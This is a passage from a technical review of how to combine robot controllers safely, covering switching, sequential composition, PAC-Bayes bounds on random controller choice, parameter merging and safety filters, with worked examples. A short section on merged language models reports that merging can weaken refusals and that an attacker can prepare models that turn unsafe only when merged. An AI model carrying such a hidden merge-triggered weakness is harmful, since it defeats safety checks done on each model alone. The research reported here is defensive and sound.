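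Agyei and Sarhadi also added noise to the state measurements and an external disturbance. On the chemical reactor, the network tracked more tightly than the conventional controller, with much calmer commands. On the two masses, both remained stable, and the network's output varied slightly more. These results are encouraging, but they test the whole controller, not the gate. The paper reports gate weights only as averages for each system, in a separate experiment with five experts. One expert had 98% of the weight on the aircraft model and 95% on a small quadrotor, while on two other systems the leading expert had about 45%. An average of 45% could come from a steady blend or from rapid switching between experts, and the counterexample above shows that this difference can matter a great deal. A noise test would have to record the weights at every step to distinguish the two.

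## Running one controller at a time instead of blending

If a machine runs only one controller at a time, the commands of two controllers cannot cancel each other, as happened in front of the obstacle when they were blended. The proof also needs neither a control-affine system nor a convex set of commands. For example, the ship that steers by heading is safe under either of its two controllers but not under their average. But engineers lose the noise reduction and intermediate behaviour that averaging provides. The command may also jump when the machine switches controllers, and safety depends on when it switches.

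### Handing over inside the next certified set

Switching to another controller is safe if the current state is in that controller's certified set, because the set lies inside the safe set and the controller keeps the state inside it. If every switch meets this condition, the machine stays safe however often it switches, provided it switches only finitely many times in any finite period.

This rule would have stopped the gate that drove the state out of the disc of radius 5. Controller 2's largest certified ellipse inside that disc is 10x₁² + 100x₂² ≤ 250. After the first quarter turn the state was at (0, −3.01), where the left-hand side is 906. That exceeds 250, so controller 1 would have had to keep running.

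Switching between two controllers is sometimes safe in only one direction. Suppose that when a cart is p metres from a wall, controller A is certified for approach speeds up to p m/s and controller B for speeds up to 5p m/s. Switching from A to B is then safe at any time. But if B takes over when the cart is 1 m from the wall and approaching at 1 m/s, a tenth of a second later the cart is at 0.85 m and moving at 1.8 m/s, which is above A's limit of 0.85 m/s at that distance. If A took over then, the cart would hit the wall 0.9 s later at 0.4 m/s.

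Safe handovers alone do not get a task done, because two controllers could pass the machine back and forth forever. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, solved this by putting the controllers in order. In their terms, one controller prepares another if it drives the state to a goal inside the other's certified set. The method has three steps:

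1. Put the controller that reaches the goal of the whole task at the top of a list.
2. Below it, add every controller that prepares it, then every controller that prepares one of those, and so on, skipping any that are already listed.
3. During operation, go down the list and run the first controller whose certified set contains the present state.

A running controller keeps the state in its own set, so it stops running only when the state enters a set higher on the list. The state eventually does, because the controller's goal lies in such a set. With n controllers there are at most n − 1 switches, which rules out instability from fast switching. The combined controller therefore reaches the task's goal from every state in the union of the certified sets. The machine also avoids the obstacles if all the sets do. In continuous time, a controller may approach its goal without reaching it,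 so the goal should lie well inside the next set.

The choice of controller depends only on the current state. If something pushes the machine off course, the machine continues with whichever controller covers the new state, if one does.

Later work made the certified sets larger and the rule easier to apply. *Control Design along Trajectories with Sums of Squares Programming* (2012) designs controllers to maximise the region that a computer can verify around a planned motion, so that fewer controllers cover the same space. *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning* (2016) covers manoeuvres of limited duration. A second manoeuvre may follow a first if every state in which the first can end is a permitted start for the second. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) describes behaviour trees, a common way of organising robot software, and shows that their "fallback"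 element carries out the third step above if the engineer lists the controllers in the same order.

### The juggling robot

Burridge and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm with a flat paddle. The arm had to bat a thrown table-tennis ball over a beam and bring it to rest at a chosen spot on the other side. They used 11 controllers, most of them copies of one juggling controller with different target positions. A juggled ball bounces too high for the controller that holds it still on the paddle, so they had to add a catching controller between juggling and holding to take energy out of the ball.

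The robot succeeded on 49 of 60 careful throws. It lost the ball five times on the way over the beam and six times between catching and holding. Burridge and colleagues had estimated the certified sets from simulations and experiments but had not proved them invariant. Noise sometimes carried the ball out of all of them. The failures do not contradict the theorem, because its assumptions did not hold exactly.

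A second series used a smaller set for the catching controller and added controllers without any certificate at the bottom of the list. The robot succeeded in 57 of 60 throws. Uncertified controllers do no harm at the bottom because they run only in states that no certified set covers.

The rule can make a machine wait. Successful runs in the first series took 17.6 seconds on average, and the robot spent 9.8 of those seconds juggling the ball beside the beam until the ball entered the small set from which the next controller could bat it across. The rule also depends on a good estimate of the state. In the first series, errors in the estimate caused 98 changes of controller that the robot reversed before it next hit the ball. Engineers can allow for such errors by shrinking each set by the largest error they expect.

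Sequential composition is preferable to blending when a task has distinct phases, such as juggling and holding, and the machine can wait between them. No proof would cover a blend of a juggling command and a holding command, and the blend would probably be useless.

### Joining certified regions

The union of several certified sets is also a set the machine can stay in, because at each of its states at least one controller is certified. Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, use this fact to build one continuous controller that covers the whole union, without explicit switching. It changes a proposed command as little as possible, subject to conditions on the barrier functions h₁, …, hₙ of the individual sets. Let h be the largest of these functions at the present state. The command must then satisfy, for every set j,

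dhⱼ/dt ≥ −αhⱼ − ω·ρ(hⱼ − h).

The function ρ is zero at zero and positive everywhere else. The controller computes ω ≥ 0 together with the command. For the set in which the machine has the largest margin, hⱼ equals h, so the last term is zero and the ordinary barrier condition applies. For the other sets, a large ω relaxes the condition, so the machine may leave them, whereas a controller built for a single set would confine the machine to that set.

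The theorem requires that at every state in the union, a single command satisfies the ordinary barrier conditions of all the sets that contain that state. Ong and colleagues call this conjunctive compatibility. It fails, for example, when a car that cannot slow down is heading straight for a pillar. At the last point where the car can still avoid the pillar, it must steer fully left or fully right. The union of the "left" and "right" sets is still safe, but no single command satisfies both conditions. The engineer then needs a rule that picks one side and keeps to it.

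Ong and colleagues simulated two spacecraft with weak actuators. The first was a satellite that had to keep its heat shield within 80° of a fixed direction. They certified five sets, one around that direction and four around directions tilted by 40°, and commanded the satellite to follow a path that went in and out of the safe set. With all five sets, the satellite stayed safe and followed the path up to the limit, which it could not reach with a single set.

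The second spacecraft orbited the asteroid Bennu and could accelerate at no more than 0.00025 m/s². It had to stay outside a debris field and within 1,225 m of the asteroid's centre. With one certified set, it could not get near the elliptical orbit the scientists wanted. Joining four sets brought it closer, and enlarging a single set by simulating its backup controller forward in time also helped. Doing both let the spacecraft follow the desired orbit for a significant part of the mission, and it remained safe in every variant.

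These simulations show that the union gives the machine more room, but the paper gives no figures for how closely the spacecraft followed their paths. It also reports no separate check that the sets were compatible. The method tests each backup trajectory only at separate instants, and the theorem assumes that these tests guarantee safety in between.

Joining the sets is better than blending when the controllers are certified on different sets, because the union also covers states where only one controller is certified.

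### A learned rule that chooses the backup

A neural network can choose among certified controllers without being part of the safety proof. In *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Janwani, Daş and colleagues, 2023), a person drives a tracked robot near an obstacle while software corrects unsafe commands. The corrections depend on which of three backup controllers the software assumes it could fall back on. The first turns the robot away from the obstacle and drives off at full speed, the second drives away without turning, and the third turns towards the obstacle and reverses away.

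Janwani and colleagues trained a network to use the last 0.75 seconds of data to guess which backup suits the driver's intention. They trained it on real drives in which the driver had marked the right choice with buttons. The network's choice matched the driver's 97% of the time.

The other 3% need not endanger the robot. Before a switch, the software can check whether the barrier conditions for the new backup hold at the present state. If they do not, it can keep the old backup, whose conditions still hold. A wrong guess then inconveniences the driver slightly. For the switch to be safe, the present state has to be in the overlap between the two backups' certified sets.

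In tests on the real robot, the distance to the obstacle stayed positive and the commands stayed within their limits. The driver reached the goal in every scenario, whereas a single fixed backup sometimes prevented the driver from reaching it. Running one controller at a time is preferable to a learned blend when the right choice depends on something hard to formalise, like a driver's intention. The network that selects the controller can be as complicated as necessary, since the proof holds for any selection.

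### Drawing one controller per run

Some controllers have only a limit on how often they fail. A blend does not inherit such limits, but a random choice does if the machine draws one controller at the start and keeps it for the whole run. Let rⱼ be the probability that controller j violates a constraint during a run, and pⱼ the probability of drawing it. If every rⱼ is at most L, the probability of a violation is

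Σ pⱼrⱼ ≤ Σ pⱼL = L.

The same calculation works for the expected number of violations, because an expectation is linear in the probabilities pⱼ. The limits must all refer to the same distribution of starting conditions and the same run length. If each of ten limits holds with 99.9% confidence, all ten hold together with at least 99% confidence.

Choosing one controller at random for each run can meet a failure limit that one of the controllers exceeds on its own. Suppose a fast controller fails in 5% of runs, a slow one fails in 1%, and the limit is 2%. Using the fast one in a quarter of runs gives an average failure rate of 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. But anyone near the machine during a fast run still faces a 5% risk of failure.

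Redrawing the controller at every step breaks the guarantee. Suppose a corridor has two pillars along its centre line, so close together that a robot cannot change sides between them. One controller passes both on the left and the other passes both on the right, so neither ever crashes. A robot that draws one of them at random for the whole run never crashes either. If it draws again at the second pillar, with equal odds each time, it gets the other controller in half of all runs and crashes. With ten such pillars in a row and a draw at each, it would get through only about once in 500 runs. The two-step example by Jansen and colleagues has a much milder form of the same problem.

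If the controllers have worst-case proofs, a robot can safely draw a new one during a run when its state is in the certified set of every controller it could draw. In the corridor, a robot that has passed the first pillar on the left is outside the certified set of the controller that keeps right, so it must not draw that controller.

Drawing one controller at random for each run is better than blending when the controllers' guarantees only limit the probability of a safety violation, or when the controllers take different routes around an obstacle. It does not help if each run has to combine the strengths of several controllers.

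### Learning the draw from data

Engineers may want to adjust the probabilities after seeing which controllers do well. The observed failure rate is then too optimistic, because they have used the same data to choose and to judge. PAC-Bayes bounds correct for this ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied them to robot controllers. The engineer fixes a distribution P₀ over the controllers, called the prior, before seeing any data. The next step is to test the controllers in N randomly drawn environments and choose a new distribution P. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the environments,

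failure rate ≤ observed rate + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)).

Both rates are averages over controllers drawn from P. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(j)·ln(P(j)/P₀(j)), which measures how much P differs from the prior P₀. The bound holds for every P at once, so the engineer may choose P after looking at the results.

With ten controllers, a uniform prior, 1,000 test environments without a failure, and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is ln(6,325) = 8.75. If the draw stays uniform, KL is zero and the bound is √(8.75/2,000), or about 6.6%. If all the weight moves to one controller, KL is ln 10 = 2.30 and the bound is √(11.05/2,000), or about 7.4%. Adapting the draw to the data in this way raises the bound by about 0.8 percentage points.

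How much the bound rises when all the weight moves to one controller depends on the prior. If the prior gives one controller 90% and splits the rest equally among the others, moving all the weight to that controller raises the bound to only 6.7%, but moving it to one of the others raises it to 8.1%. The guarantee holds only if the engineer chooses the prior before seeing the test results.

Majumdar and colleagues use the formula above to choose P and then report a tighter bound. With no observed failures, that bound is 1 − e^(−c), where c = (KL + ln(2√N/δ))/N. In the example, this gives 0.9% and 1.1% instead of 6.6% and 7.4%.

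For only ten controllers, a simpler calculation gives an even better bound. A controller that fails in 0.69% of runs has about a 0.1% chance of passing 1,000 independent tests, so the chance that at least one of ten such controllers passes is at most 1%. With 99% confidence, every controller that passed all its tests therefore fails in at most 0.69% of runs, whichever one the engineer picks. PAC-Bayes becomes useful when there are too many controllers to divide δ among, such as all possible parameter settings of a neural network. According to the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), experiments on bandit problems (single-step decision problems) suggest that PAC-Bayes helps most when the good controllers are similar.

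In one experiment, Majumdar and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot driving at 2.5 m/s among 20 to 40 cylinders. The prior was uniform over 50 steering controllers. A run counted as a failure if the robot hit something within five seconds. They chose P by minimising the bound, with δ = 0.01, and estimated the true failure rate from 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Bound on the failure rate | Estimated true failure rate |
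|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

More data brought the guarantee's bound closer to the true crash rate but hardly changed the rate itself. The robot still crashed in about one run in twelve.

Majumdar and colleagues also applied the method to a small drone with 100 controllers. Training in 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed average success rate of 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights. This result agrees with the bound but is weak support for it, since it is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 28%. The guarantee covers only new environments from the simulator.

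The review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) lists further uses of PAC-Bayes bounds in robot learning by Veer and Majumdar, Ren and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues. Some methods use the bound to certify a finished result, and others minimise it during training.

The bound limits the average failure rate over the random draw of controllers. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) stresses this difference from other statistical guarantees. If the bound is 0.9% for a uniform draw from ten controllers, that bound alone would allow one of them to fail in 9% of its runs, provided the other nine never failed. A manufacturer that draws one controller for each robot and never draws again has a guarantee only for the average robot. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed controller may be preferable where safety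 is critical.

Like other probability bounds, this one holds only for the distribution of environments in the tests, but Majumdar and colleagues also derive a version for environments that differ by a limited amount. In their example, the obstacles' average radius could be 11 cm greater than in training. With 5,000 training environments, allowing for this difference raised the bound from 7.0% to 19.7%, although the estimated failure rate with the larger obstacles was 8.2%.

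Learning a distribution from which to draw one controller is preferable to blending when the controllers have no certificates but engineers can easily test them in many realistic environments. But other statistical methods may give better results. In a benchmark in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, the paper's method did better than PAC-Bayes, even though the PAC-Bayes controller was trained on a cost function closer to the quantity the benchmark measured.

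## Averaging the parameters of learned controllers

Running one controller at a time requires storing all of them and a rule for choosing among them. Merging their parameters requires neither, because it produces one network of the original size. However, the merged network does not generally output the average of the original controllers' commands, so the safety guarantee for blended commands does not apply to it. The main 2025 and 2026 papers on merged robot controllers measure how often the robot completes its task, but not whether it stays safe.

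### Two copies of one controller that cancel out

The plant dx/dt = x + u runs away from zero without control. Let the controller be a network with a single hidden unit, u = a·tanh(bx), whose parameters are a and b, and let the safe set be −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Take these two networks:

- Network 1: a = −2 and b = 1, so u = −2·tanh(x)
- Network 2: a = 2 and b = −1, so u = 2·tanh(−x)

Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), they are the same controller. At x = 1 it commands −1.52, so dx/dt = −0.52 and the state moves back toward zero. It brings x to zero from any starting point in the safe set.

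The average of the two parameter sets is a = 0 and b = 0, which gives u = 0. The state then grows as e^t, and a state that starts at 0.1 leaves the safe set after 2.3 seconds. Averaging the commands would have left the controller unchanged, because the two networks always output the same command. The two networks also share every certificate, so a common certificate does not guarantee that averaging their parameters is safe, even though it makes blending their commands safe.

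Giving the networks unequal shares helps only if one share is much larger than the other. If network 2 has the share w, both parameters of network 1 are multiplied by 1 − 2w, and near zero the command is about −2(1 − 2w)²x. Small deviations therefore grow for any w between about 0.15 and 0.85.

Larger networks have many more such copies. Reordering the units of a tanh layer doesn't change any command, and neither does flipping the signs of a unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of ten units therefore has 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent arrangements. Two networks trained from different random starts will almost certainly end up with different arrangements, so averaging them combines parameters with unrelated functions.

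### Why networks with a common origin merge better

Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on new data. Networks fine-tuned from the same model start with the same arrangement of units and usually stay close to it. This helps because the gap between averaging the parameters and averaging the commands shrinks roughly with the square of the distance between the networks. For a fixed state, consider the command along the straight line from one set of parameters to the other, with the line's length counted as 1. If the command's second derivative along this line never exceeds K in magnitude, the command at the midpoint differs from the average of the two end commands by at most K/8. Halving the distance between the networks cuts K to about a quarter.

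For example, suppose network 1 is merged with a neighbour at a = −2.2 and b = 0.9. At x = 1, the average of their commands is −1.550 and the merged network's command is −1.554, a gap of 0.004. With a neighbour twice as far away, at a = −2.4 and b = 0.8, the gap is 0.017.

Similarly, Neyshabur and colleagues found that in large networks, error often stays low all along the straight line in parameter space between models fine-tuned from the same original. This is called linear mode connectivity. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* attributes its good results to this effect, but acknowledges that the reasons are not fully understood.

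Linear mode connectivity is an empirical regularity about error averaged over test data, so it is not a safety certificate. It also fails for some robot controllers with a common origin.

### Merging a robot model with its original or its siblings

The simplest merge averages a model before and after fine-tuning. A group at UC Berkeley did this with vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot commands. Fine-tuning such a model on a few dozen demonstrations teaches it a new task, but the model gets worse at other tasks and often fails when the scene changes slightly. The group's method, RETAIN, uses the parameters

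(1 − s)·original + s·fine-tuned,

where engineers choose the share s by trying several values in one test scene.

The group taught a real robot arm to wipe a whiteboard, using 50 demonstrations, and to put plates in a rack, using 100. Conventionally fine-tuned models scored 70–80% in the training scene but only 30–50% on average with new objects, backgrounds or camera angles. In these changed scenes, the merged models scored nearly 80% on the whiteboard task and over 60% on the plate task. They also did as well as the original model on 44 other tasks. Each score for the two new tasks comes from ten trials.

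These scores measure only task completion. At the whiteboard, the robot gets 0.2 points for picking up the eraser and a full point for erasing at least 90% of the text. It loses 0.1 points for flipping the eraser over but none for collisions or excessive force.

In *χ₀*, Yu, Sima and colleagues (2026) merged models trained on different parts of the data for a single task. Their two-armed robots folded, sorted and hung up clothes. For each task they had about 20 hours of demonstrations, which they divided at random into four subsets. They fine-tuned a copy of the same model on each subset, then took a convex combination of the four sets of parameters. They chose the coefficients by comparing prediction errors on recordings that none of the four models had seen, in which people corrected the robot after it had failed.

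In the hanging task, every version of the merge succeeded more often and worked faster than the best of the four models. Every version also beat a model trained on all the data at once, although some needed more retries. The same was true in most cases for the other two tasks, but the prediction error was a less reliable guide to the best shares in those tasks. The paper reports success rates, tasks per hour, retries and partial credit, none of which measures safety. Yu and colleagues leave open whether their method can merge models for different tasks.

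### Keeping the action interface fixed

Models for different tasks can be hard to merge even if they started from the same model. *Train Together or Merge Later?* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the difficulty to the action interface, which consists of the scaling that converts physical commands into the numbers a network works with and the layers that encode and decode them. During fine-tuning, a network can change its interface and adjust its hidden layers to compensate, but averaging breaks the compensation.

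In the smallest example, the command is d·h·z, where z is the input, h a hidden parameter and d the output scale. One network has h = 1 and d = 1, and another has h = ½ and d = 2, so both output z. The averages are h = ¾ and d = 1½, so the merged network outputs 9/8·z, which is 12.5% too much. In this linear example, averaging the parameters would give exactly the average command if both networks had the same d, but this is not true of networks in general.

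Their method, PolicyWeave, keeps the interface frozen during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned one model separately for 18 simulated kitchen tasks, with 50 demonstrations each, and tested every task in 50 episodes:

| Action interface | Success of the separate networks | Success after merging all 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed by each network | 64.1% | 17.0% |
| Shared and frozen | 65.6% | 52.8% |

The last column is an average over four merging methods. On ten longer tasks, the same four methods succeeded in 14–28% of episodes with a shared interface and in none with separate interfaces. All these networks had a common origin, so a common origin alone is not enough for merging to work.

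The complete method reached 64.7% on the kitchen tasks by merging only the networks that suited the current scene and instruction. In practice, this is closer to running one controller at a time than to averaging. On the longer tasks, it selected an average of 1.08 networks per episode and succeeded in 75.4% of episodes, compared with 73.2% when always using the single best match and 66.2% when always merging the best two.

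Zhang and colleagues measure task success, not safety, but one of their observations bears on safety. In one simulated scene, a robot had to move an object from a counter to a stove. Its base drifted 54.1 cm within 160 steps when it used a network merged from separate interfaces, but stayed within 0.1 cm of its starting point with a shared interface. A robot that drifts half a metre could hit a person standing nearby, and a success rate would not show the drift.

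### Checking whether two corrections agree

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMerge*, compare networks before deciding whether to merge them. They keep a pretrained controller frozen and train a small network for each task, which adds a correction to the controller's command. To compare two such networks, they compute both corrections, u and v, for 2,000 recorded observations. The consistency score is the product of two averages over these observations:

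- the cosine of the angle between u and v, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions
- 2·min(|u|, |v|)/(|u| + |v|), which is 1 for equal sizes

For example, the score is 0.5 for two corrections that always point in the same direction but differ threefold in size. Zhu and colleagues merge two networks if the score is at least 0.5, then train the merged network further on its tasks.

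On a real robot arm with a four-fingered hand, they learned four tasks in sequence, two with a pinch grip and two with a power grip:

| Corrections compared | Score | States flagged "dangerous" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinching a cube and pinching an apple | 0.81 | 1.25% | Merge |
| The merged pinching network and gripping a steel cup | 0.01 | 96.6% | Keep separate |
| Gripping a steel cup and gripping a plastic cup | 0.50 | 6.6% | Merge |

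Zhu and colleagues never formally define "dangerous", but a dangerous state seems to be one in which the two corrections conflict, so merging them could spoil both. They colour their plots by whether the corrections agree or oppose each other, and elsewhere they write of "conflicting states". "Dangerous" does not mean here that the robot might hurt someone or break something.

The flag probably also covers corrections that are merely unrelated. For pairs of one pinching and one gripping task, the paper reports 87–99% conflicting states and average cosines between 0.04 and 0.15. If the cosine were zero or negative in 99% of states, its average could be at most 0.01, which is below every average reported for these pairs.

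A low percentage of dangerous states does not show that the merged controller is safe, because two corrections can agree perfectly while both push the hand into the table. A high score also does not guarantee that the merged network will behave like the originals. The two tanh networks would score a perfect 1 because their commands are identical, yet the network made by averaging their parameters does nothing. Further training after each merge can repair such damage, but the final network is then no longer an average of the originals.

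Two merged networks completed the four tasks in 72.5% of trials, compared with 78.75% for four separate ones. In simulation, success after further training was 78% when only networks that passed the test were merged and 21% when all of them were merged. The paper measures only task success and how well the networks retain and transfer skills.

### What merging does to a gate

Merging can also change which experts a gate selects. In many mixtures of experts, the gate computes a score for each expert, and the experts with the highest scores are run. Suppose that for some input, one model's gate gives its three experts scores of 3, 0 and 2, and another model's gate gives 0, 3 and 2. The first gate selects expert 1 and the second selects expert 2. If the scores are linear in the gate's parameters, averaging the two gates gives scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 2, so the merged gate selects expert 3, which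 neither original gate selected.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in language models in *When Model Merging Breaks Routing*. They merged two versions of a mixture of experts, one fine-tuned for mathematics and the other for programming. About half of the expert selections differed from those of the original models. The model has a gate in each of its 16 layers, so for 99.98% of tokens (words or parts of words) the selection changed in at least one layer. With plain averaging, the score on a programming test fell from 33.5 to 20.3.

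The gate caused only part of that loss. Huang and colleagues developed a correction that makes the merged gate imitate the original ones, and it raised the score only to 20.7. In a model merged by a more elaborate method, however, restoring an original gate recovered much of the lost performance.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) object in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* that a changed selection of experts is not in itself a failure. In three families of language models, merging changed 26–54% of the selections, mostly because the gates' inputs had changed rather than their parameters. Restoring the original selections brought no reliable improvement. The test could detect damage, because restoring the selections recovered at least 12 percentage points of accuracy after they deliberately scrambled the gates in four or more layers. A changed selection may do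 little harm partly because different sets of experts often produced similar combined outputs.

Controllers may not have this redundancy. If each expert is a controller with its own certified set, a gate that picks the wrong expert can make the system unsafe even if average performance stays the same. An engineer can avoid this by leaving the gate out of the merge and checking each of its choices against the certified sets.

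### Evidence from merged language models

Merging language models can weaken a trained safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. Hammoud and colleagues raised the problem in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024). *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged chat models with their versions from before instruction training, the same operation as in RETAIN. In two models, the safety score on a test for toxic text fell to about the level of the earlier version, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. According to *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), an attacker can prepare models that behave safely on their own and become unsafe when merged. But ordinary merging need not do damage. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested all ten pairs from a pool of five task-specific models, and the merged models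 still almost never complied with harmful requests.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from controllers would be. Training makes refusals likely but does not guarantee them, so these models had no safety certificate that averaging could invalidate. The tests also count answers to a fixed list of requests. A controller's command changes the state it must respond to next, so small errors can build up in ways these tests do not capture.

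### What a proof would have to show

Existing theory covers one case, in which the networks differ only in their last layer and that layer is linear. The command is then u = Wφ(x), where φ(x) is the output of the earlier layers and W contains the parameters of the last one. Averaging W averages the commands exactly, so the theorem on command blending applies and the merged network keeps a common certificate. PolicyWeave freezes the output layers and trains the hidden ones, so this argument does not cover it.

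If the hidden layers differ, the controllers need a common certificate with some margin to spare. Suppose that at every state x in the set, each controller satisfies

∇h·f + ∇h·g·u_k + αh ≥ m(x),

where m(x) is the spare margin. The blend of their commands satisfies the same inequality. If the merged network's command differs from the blend by at most ε(x), it reduces the left-hand side by at most |∇h·g|·ε(x). The merged network therefore satisfies the barrier condition if

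|∇h·g|·ε(x) ≤ m(x)

at every state in the set.

In the tanh example, x stays between −1 and 1 only if the command is −1 or lower at x = 1 and 1 or higher at x = −1. At x = 1, network 1 and its closer neighbour command −1.55 on average, which leaves a margin of 0.55. Merging them changes the command by only 0.004, so the merged network is safe. The two mirrored networks have a margin of 0.52, but merging them changes the command by 1.52, so the proof rightly fails.

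The hard part is bounding ε(x) at every state in the set, not just at recorded observations. This calculation is demanding for a large network that works from camera images. None of the four robot papers attempts it, and their controllers have no certificates to begin with. Without such a bound, an engineer has to verify the merged network as a new controller.

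## Placing a safety filter after the combined controller

A safety filter can make a combined controller safe by changing its commands as much as safety requires before they reach the motors. This works whether the combination is a blend, a gate or a merged network, even if the original controllers' certificates are lost or never existed. But the filter needs its own barrier function, and while the machine is running, it also needs a model of the machine and an estimate of its state.

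### The smallest correction

Let u_p be the proposed command. For a control-affine system with barrier function h, the filter picks the command u that minimises

|u − u_p|² subject to ∇h·f + ∇h·g·u + αh ≥ 0.

Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, give the solution for one condition and unlimited commands. It is the correction that PoSafeNet applies to each constraint, here with the barrier condition as the constraint. Its size depends on the shortfall, the amount by which the proposal misses the condition:

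s = −(∇h·f + ∇h·g·u_p + αh).

The filter outputs

u = u_p + max(0, s)·(∇h·g)ᵀ/|∇h·g|².

Suppose a cart is 2 m from a wall, the controller sets its velocity directly, h is the distance to the wall, and α is 0.5 per second. The condition allows an approach speed of up to 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 m/s. If the combined controller outputs 1.6 m/s, the shortfall is 0.6 m/s and the filter reduces the speed to 1.0 m/s. The filter would leave an output of 0.8 m/s unchanged.

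### The guarantee belongs to the filter

The proof that the cart never reaches the wall uses only the filter's output, so it holds for any command the combined controller proposes. An assessor therefore has to check the filter's barrier function, model, sensors and software, but not the component controllers or the mixing weights. The filter must also come last, because the proof no longer applies if another stage smooths or blends the command afterwards.

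The choice of certificate determines how much the filter changes the combined controller's behaviour. The blend of cart controllers A and B was u = −6v − 13p, where p is the distance to the wall and v its rate of change. It drove the cart into the wall from a start 1 m away, moving toward the wall at 1 m/s. From the same start, a filter with either controller's certificate prevents the crash. A filter with A's certificate enforces u ≥ −2v − p. It overrides the blend at every instant, so the cart moves exactly as it would under A alone and takes 2.3 seconds to come within 10 cm of the wall. A filter with B's certificate enforces u ≥ −10v − 25p. It lets the blend run for 0.39 seconds before intervening, and the cart comes within 10 cm of the wall in 0.81 seconds.

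### Switching to a fallback

The Simplex scheme, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces an unsafe command instead of correcting it. A monitor lets the complex controller run while the machine is well inside the certified region of a simple fallback controller, and switches to the fallback near the edge of that region. This follows the rule for safe handovers, except that the complex controller needs no certificate.

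The monitor has to switch to the fallback if waiting until the next check could leave too little time for the fallback to keep the system safe. For example, suppose a cart is moving toward a wall at 3 m/s, can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and uses full braking as its fallback. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the complex controller could raise the speed to 3.2 m/s and cover 0.31 m before the next check, and stopping would then take another 2.56 m. The fallback therefore has to take over if the wall is less than 2.87 m away.

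Simplex does not require a control-affine system, and it suits fallbacks that are hard to express as a barrier condition, such as a landing procedure. However, it discards the complex controller's whole command even when a small change would be enough. The machine can also alternate between braking and driving back towards the edge.

*Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* describes a compromise, which sends the machine

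(1 − μ)·proposal + μ·backup command

with the smallest μ between 0 and 1 that keeps it safe. At each step, software simulates the backup controller forward, as Yun and colleagues do to find their invariant set. Each point it checks on the predicted path gives a condition of the form a + bμ ≥ 0, so the answer is the largest value of −a/b among the conditions with positive b, or zero if all of these are negative. For the cart that proposes 1.6 m/s and has standing still as its backup, a = −0.6 and b = 1.6. This gives μ = 0.375 and a speed of 1.0 m/s, the same as the filter's.

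The method always has a solution, because μ = 1 gives the backup controller. It also respects command limits if the permitted commands form a convex set. In a simulation, an aircraft flying at 200 m/s had to stay behind a virtual fence while its main controller steered toward a point beyond it. The backup was a turn with a 45° bank, which at this speed has a radius of about 4.1 km. The aircraft flew smoothly along the fence without crossing it. An older scheme that computes μ from the safety margin by a fixed formula also kept the aircraft behind the fence, but made it roll back and forth.

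The new method had to integrate 24 differential equations at each step, compared with 72 for a full filter based on the same backup. But it interpolates between two commands, so it can pick only points on the line between them, while the full filter can pick any permitted combination of roll and pull-up.

### Mixing controllers for a new task, then filtering

In their drone work, Song and colleagues first filter the controller for each known task. For a new target, they mix the filtered commands and then filter the mixture. A controller gets more weight if its own target is close to the new one and if its expected remaining cost from the current state is low.

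Song and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated team of three drones, two of which flew as a pair. In ten runs without the filter, random disturbances sometimes pushed the third drone into an obstacle. In ten runs with it, every drone kept clear. They then repeated their single-drone mixing experiment with a team of five. Every drone avoided the obstacles and ended within the accepted distance of the new target. They ran several simulations and selected the best command for each drone, so this result is not a success rate.

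The paper describes the mixture as inexact and easily disrupted by noise. The final filter can keep drones controlled by such a mixture away from obstacles, but it cannot make the mixture accurate. It also does not prevent collisions between drones in the team, because each drone's barrier functions depend only on its own state and the obstacles.

The filter's theoretical guarantee is also too strong. Song and colleagues use a lemma stating that a drone with random disturbances stays safe with probability one if the average change of h satisfies a barrier condition. This lemma is false. Suppose a cart's distance p to a wall changes at the rate −p plus random jolts of constant strength. The average change satisfies the condition, but p ends up fluctuating around zero, so the cart eventually hits the wall. Song and colleagues add a safety margin, which makes such failures rarer but does not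 rule them out.

### BarrierIK for assisted teleoperation

Guler and colleagues place a safety filter called BarrierIK after the blend in their teleoperation system. This inverse-kinematics solver converts a target for the robot's hand into angles for the arm's seven joints, following the blended target as closely as a barrier condition allows. In that condition, h for each obstacle is the smallest distance between the obstacle and any part of the arm, minus a safety margin.

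In simulation, Guler and colleagues compared BarrierIK with a solver that ignored obstacles and one that only penalized getting close to them. In one task, the arm had to reach through four windows of a shelf-like frame, and in the other it had to hold its position among three slowly moving cylinders. Each task had 40 trials, and all solvers followed the same predefined path. Joint jerk measures how abruptly the joints' acceleration changes.

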